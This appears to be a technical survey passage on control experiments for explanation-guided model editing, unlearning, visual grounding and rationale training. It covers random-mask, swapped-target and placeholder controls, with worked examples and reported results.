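In some published experiments, random scores or words produced much or all of an improvement that seemed to come from an explanation. The case closest to model editing concerns machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of certain training data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. SalUn, a widely used unlearning method, uses saliency scores to select the weights it changes. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) had SalUn change randomly selected weights instead, and the model retained about as much of what it was supposed to forget as it did with the saliency-based selection.

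### Saliency masks in unlearning

The model in these experiments is ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and the task is to make it forget one class of pictures, such as cats. SalUn starts by computing the gradient of the model's loss on the cat pictures. The saliency score of a weight is the absolute value of its entry in that gradient. A mask m then marks the half of the weights with the highest scores. Training resumes with a random wrong label on every cat picture and the correct labels on all the others, and each step changes only the marked weights:

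θ_new = θ − η (m ⊙ ∇L)

Here θ contains the model's weights, L is the loss computed with the wrong labels, η is the step size, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so a weight with a 0 in the mask keeps its value. The wrong labels push the model away from "cat" regardless of which weights the mask selects.

Habbati and colleagues varied only the mask. One control used a random mask with the same number of weights as the saliency mask. Another used no mask, so every weight could change, which corresponds to a uniform-saliency control. They also tested the Fisher mask, which ranks weights by the average squared gradient instead of the size of the average gradient. All conditions started from the same trained model and used the settings released with SalUn, so any advantage from tuning went to the saliency mask. The tests covered all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100,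 both collections of small images, with three random seeds per class.

Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0% with the saliency mask, with the random mask and with no mask. But a model can stop predicting a class and still represent it internally. To measure this, Habbati and colleagues averaged the network's internal features over five pictures of the forgotten class and counted how many other pictures of the class they could identify from this average. They call this measure prototype recovery.

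| Model | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-10 | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94.3% | 67.9% |
| Saliency mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |

On CIFAR-10, every pair of masks passed an equivalence test, meaning that the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 percentage points. An ordinary significance test cannot show that two masks perform equally, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. However, recovery had barely moved from its starting point of 94.3%, so the random mask matched the saliency mask on a task where both failed. CIFAR-100 is more informative because recovery fell in all four conditions to about the level of a network that had never seen the class, but the results varied so much between classes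 that most of the equivalence tests were inconclusive.

The linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's features, is a steadier measure. On this measure, the conditions differed by at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 points on CIFAR-100. The 5-point margin is too wide here, because SalUn (92.5%) and a network retrained without the class (87.4%) are only 5.1 points apart on CIFAR-100. The small differences are therefore better evidence of equality than the passed tests.

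At 50% density, these masks overlap with random ones enough to hide part of a true difference. Habbati and colleagues therefore also tried masks of 10%, 30% and 70% on three classes. On CIFAR-10, the real and random masks gave similar results even at 10%, where they share only a tenth of their weights. On CIFAR-100, the results were noisier, with no consistent advantage for either. They also report that the overlap between saliency masks and random masks matches chance at every density, and conclude that the saliency mask is statistically indistinguishable from a random one. This check adds no evidence, because the random masks are drawn independently of the saliency mask, so any fixed mask would give the same result, however good it was.

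### Why the choice of weights mattered so little

Habbati and colleagues propose that a random mask works nearly as well as a saliency mask because the gradient already determines where the model changes. Before any masking, about 92% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10, and 81% on CIFAR-100, lies in the last two of the network's four blocks and its output layer. The update therefore acts mostly on these late layers whichever mask is used. Consistent with this, unlearning barely changed the early layers' representations of the images but changed the last block's a lot, and the pattern was nearly the same with the saliency mask, the random mask and no mask.

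A simpler reason is that the random mask also nearly matched the saliency mask by layer, though not by design. The late layers contain about 94% of the network's weights, a figure inferred from the reported make-up of the masks. A random mask would therefore place about 94% of its selection there, and the saliency mask places 92%. The experiment thus provides little evidence about explanations that strongly favour some layers over others.

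A further test by Habbati and colleagues shows that the layer can matter. They froze the last block and the output layer, leaving a quarter of the weights trainable. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to 0–4%, so the model can stop predicting "cat" without changing the late weights. But prototype recovery on CIFAR-100 stayed at 59.0%, compared with 25.5% for the saliency mask. They acknowledge that this falsifies part of their account, since the concentration of the gradient does not determine whether a masked update can suppress the answer.

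They also argue that the saliency masks contain little information about the class in question, because masks for different classes overlap heavily. The reported overlap suggests otherwise. On CIFAR-10, the masks for two classes share about 57% of their weights, and two random masks of this size would share 50%. Masks that ignored the class would be almost identical. When Habbati and colleagues kept the pictures of a class and scrambled the labels, the new mask shared about 80% of its weights with the original, so the selection is not just noise either. It seems to depend on the pictures of the class but to make no difference to the outcome. (The Fisher mask shares about 91% of its weights with the saliency mask on CIFAR-10 and 97% on CIFAR-100, so it is hardly a second test.)

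Equal results here mean that the same amount of the class remains in the model. Habbati and colleagues acknowledge that a mask may still reduce the computation needed for unlearning or protect parts of the model from unnecessary changes.

### Visual hints and regularisation

Training a model on explanations has the same confound as editing a model with them, because the training procedure may help whatever the explanations contain. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, found an early example of this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Such models often ignore the picture and give the answer that was most common for that type of question in training. Two methods, HINT and SCR, try to prevent this with human hints about which regions of the picture are relevant. They compute a gradient-based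 saliency score for each region and penalise the model when its scores disagree with the hints.

Shrestha and colleagues tested on VQA-CPv2, a dataset whose answer frequencies differ between training and testing, so guessing from the question fails. They replaced the human hints with random scores between 0 and 1, either drawn once or redrawn on every pass through the data. They also tried inverted hints, in which each region received 1 minus its human score.

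| Hints | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, drawn once | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Overlap with the human hints cannot explain this result, because the inverted hints favour exactly the regions that people considered least relevant.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the improvement to regularisation. In training, unlike in editing, this means anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Here it would weaken the model's tendency to guess the answer from the question. Several of their results support this explanation. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, depending on the method and the hints. On VQAv2, where guessing works because each answer is about as common in testing as in training, the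 same methods reduced test accuracy from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%.

They also built a regulariser that uses no hints. Its penalty pushes the score of every possible answer, including the correct one, towards zero. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, it reached 48.9% on VQA-CPv2, about the same as HINT and SCR. The human hints had some effect on where the model looked. For HINT, the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones in about 30% of correct answers, a higher share than with random or inverted hints. But this did not make the answers more accurate.

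Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) then developed *VisFIS*, a method that does depend on the hints. It trains the model to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone, to be uncertain when given only irrelevant ones, to give irrelevant regions no weight, and to have saliency scores that agree with the human ones. On CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, they tested the model on questions whose answer frequencies differed from those in training. Accuracy was 36.8% without hints, 43.8% with correct hints and 33.3% with random ones. Random hints also reduced accuracy below the baseline on two datasets of photographs and with a second model.

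The harm from random hints is unsurprising in a method like this, since they would often teach the model to be uncertain about a region it needs. But some of the improvement doesn't require hints. When Ying and colleagues trained the model on pictures with randomly chosen regions removed, accuracy rose to 39.1%, about a third of the way from the baseline to VisFIS.

Human hints might also fail to beat random ones because the human hints are poor. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, examined the hints for GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. The model receives a list of objects that another program has detected in the photograph, not the photograph itself. This list contained all the relevant objects with the right descriptions for only 30% of the training questions. The usual method of transferring hints to the list, which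 matches them by location, marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 of those matched a relevant object in content.

Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training data and matched the hints by content. They then tested on questions with shifted answer frequencies whose relevant objects were all in the list. VisFIS improved accuracy by 6.3 points over the same model without hints, compared with 1.7 points under the usual conditions. HINT went from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.6. With the missing objects added but the hints still matched by location, the gains were 3.9 points for VisFIS and 0.9 for HINT, so more accurate hints helped by themselves. The same corrections brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, a dataset with sparser annotations. Reich and Schultz did not rerun the VQA-CPv2 comparison, but their results make it plausible that the largely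 random content of some "real" hints explains why they perform like random ones.

### Random words and mismatched rationales

Written explanations allow a similar test. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model Mistral-7B to rate how natural a conversation sounds. Other language models supplied the ratings and explanations for 10,000 training conversations. Shah, Cogill and colleagues trained the model on both but evaluated only its ratings.

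In the control, Shah and colleagues replaced each explanation with random words. One version took the words from a dictionary, another from the combined vocabulary of all the explanations, and a third from explanations for the same rating. Two more versions drew frequent words more often, which did not help. Averaged over six test sets, the mean squared error was 0.0180 without explanations, 0.0161 with random words from the combined vocabulary, and 0.0125 with the original explanations. On a separate set of 500 human-rated conversations, the random words did practically as well as the original explanations, with errors of 0.0118 and 0.0117, compared with 0.0175 without explanations.

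Shah and colleagues suggest that the random words work as regularising noise, much as adding noise to pictures can help an image classifier. This can only be part of the answer, because random dictionary words add just as much noise but gave results similar to or slightly worse than using no explanations on three of the six test sets. Words from real explanations probably help because they still indicate what the ratings are about. A word like "repetitive" is informative even out of order, and words from explanations with the same rating, which reveal more about that rating, worked better than words from the combined vocabulary. Drawing random words from real explanations therefore removes the reasoning but leaves some of the content.

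Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) had earlier tested the regularisation hypothesis with whole explanations in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*. They trained BART-large, an older language model, on 1,000 examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and to write a rationale for each answer. In the control, they shuffled the human rationales so that each example received one written for another. If learning to write rationales only regularises the model, shuffled rationales should help too.

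Shuffled rationales mostly lowered accuracy. Without rationales, the model scored 84.6% on the ordinary test set and 71.2% on CAD, a set of sentence pairs that annotators had edited to change the correct answer. The original rationales raised these scores by 1.1 and 1.8 points, and the shuffled ones lowered them by 0.6 and 2.1 points. The exception was HANS, a test for reliance on superficial cues such as shared words, where shuffled rationales raised accuracy by 0.9 points and the originals by 0.4. Accuracy on HANS was barely above 50% in all conditions, about what guessing would achieve, so neither gain means much. Three other models showed a similar trend.

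The results may differ from the previous experiment's because a list of random words contains no claim, while a shuffled rationale is fluent text that is usually wrong about its example. Even correct explanations can do harm if they are about the wrong thing. In a second task, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, Ross and colleagues compared rationales for why the right answer is right with rationales for why the other answers are wrong. The first kind raised accuracy from 48.3% to 50.5%, and the second lowered it to 44.2%. The second kind still did harm when shortened to the length limit of the first.

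### Swapped rationales in the prompt

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, tested explanations without training the models. They gave four language models, from Mistral-7B to Llama-3.3-70B, prompts with six solved examples and a rationale for each. In the control, each example had a rationale from another example in the same dataset. Swapping the rationales this way lowered accuracy by 3.8 to 10.2 points on average, depending on which people or models wrote them. Rationales from an entirely different dataset lowered it by 7.5 points.

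Dhaini and colleagues measured these drops against prompts with matching rationales, which they had selected using a measure of faithfulness, so the drops do not show whether swapped rationales are better than none. The table below adds the results for prompts without rationales. For each task, it uses the source that did best with matching rationales, and the last column is calculated from the reported drop.

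| Task | Source of the rationales | No rationales | Matching | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (ECQA) | People | 79.1% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | People | 72.4% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
| Sarcasm (SNARKS) | o3-mini | 58.7% | 81.6% | 75.5% |
| Logical expressions | GPT-4o-mini | 67.1% | 92.6% | 74.5% |
| Causal judgement | o3-mini | 61.9% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | The tested model | 72.4% | 76.3% | 74.1% |

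Prompts with swapped rationales scored higher than prompts with none on sarcasm, logic and mathematics, and lower on the other three tasks. The comparison is rough, because the prompts without rationales used randomly chosen examples and picking the best source inflates the scores for matching rationales. Still, the gain of almost 17 points on sarcasm is too large to dismiss.

Swapped rationales probably help because prompts with rationales also tell the model to explain its own answer. When asked to reason step by step without any examples, the models scored 75.2% on the sarcasm task, almost the same as with swapped rationales. A fairer baseline would keep the examples, leave out their rationales and still ask the model to explain its answer.

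### The share that belongs to the explanation

With a result for no intervention, one for the random control and one for the real explanation, the explanation's share of the gain is

share = (real − random) / (real − none)

If random explanations work about as well as real ones, the share of the improvement that comes from the explanations' content is close to zero. For HINT on VQA-CPv2, this share is 0.1 out of 8.1 points, or about 1%, so practically all of the improvement came from the procedure. The share isn't meaningful when there is hardly any improvement to divide, as with prototype recovery on CIFAR-10. A share near zero also applies only to the explanations tested, and more accurate ones might have done better.

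When random content helps but real content helps more, the share of the gain that depends on real content lies between 0 and 100%. For the explanations of conversation ratings, it is 65% when the control uses random words from the explanations' combined vocabulary. It would be higher with dictionary words, which helped less, so the share means little unless the control is named.

The share exceeds 100% when random content does harm. For VisFIS on CLEVR-XAI, correct hints were 10.5 points better than random ones but only 7.0 points better than no hints, because random hints lowered the score by 3.5 points. The share is therefore 150%. Both differences are worth reporting, because the first shows that the content matters and the second shows how much a user gains from the method. The share can also vary between tasks for the same method. For GrAInS, the steering method that masks high-saliency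 tokens, it was about two thirds on TruthfulQA but about 124% on FaithEval, where random tokens did slight harm.

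## Swapping the target and alternative tokens

The swapped-target control tests whether the result depends on which token the experimenter chose to promote. A random-saliency control cannot test this because it keeps the same target and alternative tokens. If the choice of tokens determines the direction of an edit, swapping them should reverse the change in the margin. In the running example, the real edit promotes "are" over "is" and raises the margin, so an edit that promotes "is" over "are" should lower it. If the margin rises both times, something other than the choice of tokens caused some of the rise.

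The target and alternative tokens determine both the saliency scores, which set the generic edit's weights w_i, and the vectors u_i, which set the direction in which each position pushes. An experimenter can therefore swap the tokens in the explanation, in the edit's objective (the quantity the edit is meant to increase), or in both, and the resulting edits can be completely different.

### What the exchange does to the edit

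Exchanging the tokens turns the margin z_t − z_a into z_a − z_t, its negative. The gradient changes sign with it, and so do the scores and the vectors:

s_i(a,t) = −s_i(t,a) and u_i(a,t) = −u_i(t,a)

Swapping the target and alternative tokens reverses the sign of the contrastive scores from gradient × input, erasure and Integrated Gradients. It doesn't change the contrastive gradient norm, because that method adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Yin and Neubig left the gradient norm out of their study with human participants partly because its scores have no direction.

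The effect of an exchange depends on how the editor turns scores into weights.

| Weights | Exchange in the explanation only | Exchange in the objective only | Exchange in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | Original edit | Exact reverse | Exact reverse |
| Signed scores | Exact reverse | Exact reverse | Original edit |
| Positive scores only | Other input tokens, still promoting t | Exact reverse | Other input tokens, promoting a |

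With absolute scores, exchanging the tokens in the explanation alone changes nothing, so an unchanged result is no evidence about the explanation. With signed scores, exchanging the tokens in both places repeats the original edit exactly, because the two minus signs cancel: (−s_i)(−u_i) = s_i u_i.

This cancellation also reveals a defect in the editor, since its update is the same whichever token the user wants to promote. Suppose that "keys" has a score of 1, "cabinet" has −1 and the other words have 0. With the values of c_i and η from the running example, the signed edit changes the margin by 1.5 × (1.0 − 2.5) = −2.25. It pushes towards "is" even when the user asks for "are". (If the editor also divides the signed scores by their sum, the sum changes sign too, and the weights stay the same after an exchange.)

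Keeping only the positive scores avoids this defect. With the same scores, the real edit puts all its weight on "keys" and raises the margin by 1.5. Swapping the tokens only in the objective lowers the margin by 1.5. Swapping them only in the explanation moves the weight to "cabinet" but still promotes "are", which raises the margin by 3.75. Swapping them in both places lowers it by 3.75. On this prompt, the edit with the reversed explanation raises the margin more than the real edit does, even though it puts its weight on the wrong noun.

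Swapping the target and alternative tokens in the objective while keeping the weights fixed is the cleanest test of direction, because it reverses the update under all three rules. But it is a weak test of the scores, since an edit with equal or random weights reverses just as well. Swapping the tokens only in the explanation tests the scores, provided that the editor uses their signs. Swapping them in both places shows what the complete editor does in response to the opposite request. GrAInS has no separate objective. Swapping the tokens there turns the helpful tokens into the harmful ones and reverses the steering vector, as long as the same rule fixes the signs of the principal components.

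The symmetry breaks if the editor minimises the target's cross-entropy loss, −log p_t, instead of raising the margin. A small step on this loss raises the target's logit in proportion to 1 − p_t and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. If the step acts directly on the logits, the margin rises in proportion to 1 + p_a − p_t. After swapping the target and alternative tokens, the original margin falls in proportion to 1 + p_t − p_a.

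Suppose that "is" has a probability of 0.50 and "are" 0.18, so the margin is about −1. The two rates are then 1.32 and 0.68, and the real edit moves the margin almost twice as far as the swapped one even if the explanation contributes nothing. Both edits also lower the logits of all other words. Subtracting the alternative's loss from the target's removes this asymmetry, because the normalising terms cancel and leave only the negative of the margin.

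### The directional and non-directional parts

Let R be the change in the margin after the real edit and W the change after the swapped edit. Both are measurements of the same margin, z_t − z_a in the original order, relative to the unedited model. Their effects split into two parts:

directional part = (R − W) / 2

non-directional part = (R + W) / 2

Suppose R is +2.4 logits and W is −1.8. The directional part is then 2.1 logits and the non-directional part is 0.3. Each edit moves the margin by 2.1 logits towards the token it promotes, and both move it another 0.3 towards "are". If the margin starts at −1, it ends at 1.4 after the real edit and at −2.8 after the swapped one.

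R and W are both changes from the same starting point, so a preference the model already had for one of the tokens is not counted in either part. The starting point cancels from R − W, so only the non-directional part requires a measurement of the unedited model.

The arithmetic is always exact, but its interpretation depends on the edits. If the swapped update is the exact reverse of the real one and the margin responds linearly, W equals −R and the non-directional part is zero. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a simplified model of this kind, in which adding a vector to an activation shifts the logits in proportion to its strength. In a full network, the layers between the edit and the output make the response nonlinear, so even an exact reversal leaves a non-directional part, which comes mainly from this nonlinearity.

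Repeating both edits at half the step size helps to identify the cause of the non-directional part. The directional part should fall by about half, from 2.1 to 1.05. If the non-directional part comes from curvature, it should fall to about a quarter, from 0.3 to 0.075. If it only falls to 0.15, the two updates probably share a component, as they do with the cross-entropy loss.

The split is only approximate when the swapped update is not the exact reverse of the original. If an editor keeps the positive scores and the experimenter exchanges the tokens in both places, the running example gives R = 1.5 and W = −3.75. The directional part is 2.625 and the non-directional part is −1.125, even though every effect in the example is linear. The non-directional part arises because the two edits write through different nouns. Edits with many steps have a similar problem because the two models and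 their gradients differ after the first step.

Accuracy is a poor scale for splitting an edit's effect into directional and non-directional parts. In the example with R = +2.4, the model starts with the wrong verb, so its accuracy on the prompt is 0%. The real edit raises it to 100%, while the swapped edit leaves it at 0% because it cannot go lower. Half of the effect then seems non-directional, compared with an eighth when measured in logits. If a model instead starts near 100%, the real edit has almost no room to improve it.

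The non-directional part can have one sign in percentage points and the opposite sign in log-odds. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) used a paired design with prompts instead of edits, recording how often a model chose an option with no hint, with a hint for it, and with the same hint for the other option. In an extreme case, DeepSeek chose one option 47% of the time without a hint, 95% with a hint for it and 2% with the reverse. In percentage points, the changes are +48 and −45, and the non-directional part is +1.5. In log-odds, which correspond to the logit margin when there are only two options, the changes are about +3.06 and −3.77, and the non-directional part is about −0.35.

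Blandfort and colleagues measure asymmetry in log-odds, as twice the non-directional part apart from its sign. Where the model showed no clear preference without a hint, 44.4% of conditions were significantly asymmetric in a task about whom to save, and 39.3% were in a test of social stereotypes. Of the significant effects, 17.7% in the first test and 10.5% in the second went against the hint. Some asymmetry is therefore normal even when the two requests are mirror images.

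Averages can hide prompts on which an edit has the opposite of its intended effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the share of prompts where steering lowers the logit difference it should raise, and measures the average difference at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Both measures suit a swapped-target control, and plotting the average difference across negative and positive strengths shows at what strength the reversal starts to fail.

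### Choosing the alternative token

When an edit corrects an error, the alternative is normally the wrong token that the model produced. In a long answer, someone first has to find where the error begins. Tan and colleagues had four language models propose the first wrong token, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two models agreed. If proposals within three tokens of each other count as agreement, at least two models agreed in more than 86% of cases on each of the three benchmarks with reported figures.

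They then looked for the token that should have taken its place (their "contrast token", the target here). They searched the model's ten highest-ranked tokens at that position and took the first that would lead to a more correct continuation. If none would, they searched the top ten of a larger model from the same family, and if that failed they chose a token by hand. The model also had to recover when they substituted the new token. Finally, the wrong token's logit had to exceed the right one's by more than 1, because differences in numerical precision alone can shift logits by up to about 0.5.

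These requirements exclude many errors. Tan and colleagues found no suitable token for 67.3% of failures in instruction following and 68% in agent tasks, compared with 37.7% in mathematics and 36.8% in coding. A swapped-target control built this way therefore covers only errors that one token can repair.

The exact choice of tokens may matter less than these losses suggest. Tan and colleagues tried three other token pairs for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.51 of the ten input tokens that contributed most to the wrong answer stayed the same. But 12 failures is a small sample, and some of this overlap was inevitable if all the pairs had the same wrong token.

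The two swapped tokens should differ only in the property the edit is meant to change. "Is" and "are" differ in number, but "was" and "are" also differ in tense, so swapping that pair reverses both the number and the tense that the edit asks for. The alternative should also be plausible after the prompt. Otherwise, the swapped edit has to promote a word that the model would hardly ever produce.

Yin and Neubig took some of these pairs from BLiMP's pairs of nearly identical sentences and others from words that GPT-2 often confuses. They measured confusion by adding up the probability that the model gives to one word wherever the text contains the other, then dividing by the number of sentences.

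### Doubt and continuation in VERS

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) reports a close parallel to the swapped-target control for activation edits. The model, Qwen3-1.7B, writes out its reasoning before it answers and often interrupts itself with "Wait" to check a step. One auxiliary model describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds an activation from a description. The last paragraph of each description predicts what Qwen3-1.7B will write next.

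The doubt edit replaces this prediction with a check, such as "Wait, let me double-check that," and the continue edit replaces it with the next ordinary step. For each edit, Vitenko rebuilds one activation from the old description and one from the new. He scales the difference between them to a quarter of the length of the model's activation at a paragraph break, then adds it to that activation. As a control, he adds a random vector of the same length.

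Vitenko tested 200 paragraph breaks before an ordinary paragraph and 200 before one that began with "Wait". The table shows how often the next paragraph started with doubt.

| Added at the break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Random vector | 6.5% | 94.1% |
| Continue edit | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Doubt edit | 35.1% | 96.7% |

Both columns are needed. Before ordinary paragraphs, the continue edit lowers the rate exactly as much as the random vector does, so this drop isn't evidence that the edit's direction matters. Before "Wait", the rate is already so high that the doubt edit can barely raise it. Each edit has a clear effect only where the model would otherwise have done the opposite.

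Log-odds make the columns easier to compare. The directional part is similar before ordinary paragraphs (1.03) and before "Wait" (1.16), but the non-directional part is +0.70 before ordinary paragraphs and −1.10 before "Wait". Log-odds have no floor or ceiling that could produce this non-directional part, so the doubt and continue edits are evidently not exact opposites.

A further experiment confirms this. Vitenko averaged the continue edits from 35 paragraph breaks into one direction, N, and the doubt edits from the same breaks into another, P. Adding N throughout the reasoning removed about 90% of the doubt paragraphs on easy math questions. On a harder set, where the unedited model wrote 27 to 29 doubt paragraphs per answer, he tried to get more doubt paragraphs with either −N or P.

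| Strength | Change in doubt paragraphs with −N | Change in doubt paragraphs with P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +24.5 | +0.17 |
| 0.5 | +50.9 | +1.26 |
| 1.0 | +194.6 | −1.13 |

All the confidence intervals for P include zero, so exchanging the text of the explanation did not work, whereas reversing the vector did. At full strength, −N also broke the model, with 55% of answers reaching the token limit, up from 0.75%. The two directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.022. Vitenko points out that both are differences from the original description, so they need not be opposites.

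A true swap would take the activation rebuilt from the "doubt" text and subtract the one rebuilt from the "continue" text. Exchanging the texts would then reverse the vector by construction. Vitenko also suggests that P failed because the 35 breaks all came right before doubt, so their activations may already have contained most of what the doubt edit was supposed to add.

### Reversing the case or the sign

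An experimenter can also keep the edit fixed, instead of reversing it, and apply it to cases with the opposite correct answer. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, did this for errors in which a model writes a plus where a minus belongs, or the reverse. At the point of the error, they subtracted from the model's activations a direction that represents the sign. On Llama-3.3-70B, this reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in integration problems.

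The same edit also turned correct minus signs into errors, but it changed none of the 72 correct plus signs, and random directions had no effect. The effect is therefore directional, but the edit pushes the model towards plus whether or not plus is correct. On Mistral-Small, the edit turned correct answers of both kinds into errors, which suggests general disruption. On Phi-4, it reversed almost no signs. The median margin there was 17.8 logits, so an edit could shift the margin by several logits without changing any sign, and the effect would be visible only in the margin.

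Some edits are directional but have the wrong sign. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) studies vectors that steer away from the concept they are supposed to promote. The experiments include ITI, which steers many attention heads and gives all their vectors the same sign. Using validation data to identify and flip the inverted vectors improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments. In a swapped-target control, an inverted vector would produce a negative R and a positive W. An experimenter who then switches to the better sign has tuned the edit, so the sign of the random controls should be chosen in the same way.

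### Opposite ends of a ranking

COAR-Edit, an earlier weight editor, reverses the goal of an edit by using the opposite end of the same ranking. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) first switch off many random sets of an image classifier's components, such as its convolutional filters. They then use linear regression to estimate how much each component contributes to the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival. COAR-Edit ranks the components by comparing each one's average contribution on the images to be changed with its average on other images. It sets the lowest-ranked components to zero to raise the margin, or the highest-ranked components to zero to lower it.

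Shah, Ilyas and Mądry corrected one wrong prediction, from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen", by removing three of the 22,720 filters in a network trained on ImageNet. They could fix every error in the validation set with a separate edit for each, and the median drop in overall accuracy was at most 0.2%. To make the network forget the class "chain-link fence", they removed eight filters from the other end of the ranking. Accuracy on that class fell from 66% to 20%, with little effect on other classes.

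These two results do not give an R and a W, because they concern different images. The exchange also changes only which filters are selected, since the edit sets them to zero in both cases. Removing parts of a network tends to damage it, so even a random selection might lower the margin somewhat. The corrected errors are therefore better evidence for the ranking than the forgotten class is, although the small loss on other classes shows that the forgetting was selective too.

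### Reversing the meaning of the request

An edit can pass a swapped-target control without reflecting what the request means. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding "not" to the edit or the test prompt, which reverses the meaning, while keeping the same target token. Often the output did not reverse. On ZsRE, a factual question dataset, the nine editors produced the target in 93.6% to 96.4% of ordinary tests on Llama-3-8B. They still produced it in 83.0% to 88.6% of tests when only the test prompt was negated, and in 81.9% to 91.9% when only the edit was. On Qwen2.5-7B, the editor AdaEdit produced the target slightly more often after a negative edit (89.7%) than after an affirmative one (87.5%).

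The failure after a negative edit is unsurprising given how these editors work. They write the new fact at the last token of the subject, "Darrieux" in the earlier example. In a left-to-right model, the hidden state at this token is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edit therefore attaches the new output to the same internal input in both cases, and its objective still promotes "English". A swapped-target control would promote "French" instead, and an editor of this kind would very likely make the model output it.

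The scoring rule matters here too. On Wiki-Counterfact, MEMIT's rate with a negative prompt is 6.2%, which looks like a successful reversal, but the rate is 80.3% under the lenient rule, which only compares the target with the old answer. Liu and colleagues do not report the unedited model's results on the same negative prompts, so neither figure shows how much the edit contributed. For example, "English" was already a true completion of "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" before the edit.

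Liu and colleagues avoid part of this problem with a test whose correct answer is not the target token. They ask the edited model whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true, and they exclude statements the model accepted both before and after the edit. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B and the CounterFact data, the model answered "true" in 64.6% of cases, although it produced the target in 98.2% of the ordinary tests. Making "English" more likely would not help the model answer this question, so at least some of these edits changed more than the preference for one token.

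## Substituting a neutral placeholder token

A placeholder control removes half of the edit request by replacing either "are" or "is" with a neutral token n, such as an underscore, while a swapped-target control reverses the whole request. This shows how much of the change in the margin comes from promoting the target and how much from suppressing the alternative. A placeholder can also replace words in the prompt to test whether the edit depends on them.

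### Three places for a placeholder

If the placeholder replaces the alternative, the edit's objective changes from z_t − z_a to z_t − z_n. The edit still promotes "are", but the objective no longer includes a term that penalizes "is".

If the placeholder replaces the target, the objective becomes z_n − z_a. The edit lowers the score of "is" without specifically promoting "are" over other verbs. If the model then writes "are", it was probably already the model's second-ranked token, and the edit did not need to include the correct answer as a target.

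The experimenter can make either replacement in the explanation instead of the objective, but this changes what the scores explain. According to *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), the question being answered depends on the alternative token. Comparing "are" with "is" explains the model's choice of number, whereas comparing "are" with an underscore mostly explains why a verb comes next, so words unrelated to number may receive high scores. The result resembles an ordinary explanation of "are" alone, which Yin and Neubig wanted to avoid.

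The third use replaces words in the prompt and keeps both output tokens the same. For example, replacing "keys" to give "The _ to the cabinet" removes the evidence that the subject is plural. GrAInS masks tokens in this way, and Integrated Gradients needs a placeholder as its starting point, so the choice of placeholder can change the saliency scores even when the objective stays the same. An experimenter can also compute the whole edit on the masked prompt and test it on the real one. If this edit raises the margin as much as the original edit does, the original did not depend on "keys".

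### Promotion and suppression

Subtracting and adding z_n splits the margin into two parts:

z_t − z_a = (z_t − z_n) + (z_n − z_a)

The first part promotes the target and the second suppresses the alternative. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the vectors in the generic edit split in the same way:

u_i(t,a) = u_i(t,n) + u_i(n,a)

If the step size η and the weights w_i stay fixed, the two partial updates add up exactly to the full update, but their effects on the margin add up only to first order. The updates no longer add up to the full one if the editor recomputes the weights for each pair of tokens, or if the experimenter rescales the partial updates to the length of the full one. This test should therefore use weights from the original scores and leave the partial updates unscaled.

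In the running example, the edit through "keys" raises the margin by 1.5. Suppose promoting only "are" raises the logit of "are" by 1.6 and the logit of "is" by 0.7, because the two verbs share part of their gradient. Promoting only "is" raises the logit of "is" by 1.3 and that of "are" by 0.7. Promoting the underscore raises its own logit by 1.0 and each verb's by 0.2, and promoting either verb raises the underscore's logit by 0.2. Subtracting these effects gives the following changes in the logits.

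| Edit | "are" | "is" | Underscore | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion: "are" over underscore | +1.4 | +0.5 | −0.8 | +0.9 |
| Suppression: underscore over "is" | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Full: "are" over "is" | +0.9 | −0.6 | 0 | +1.5 |

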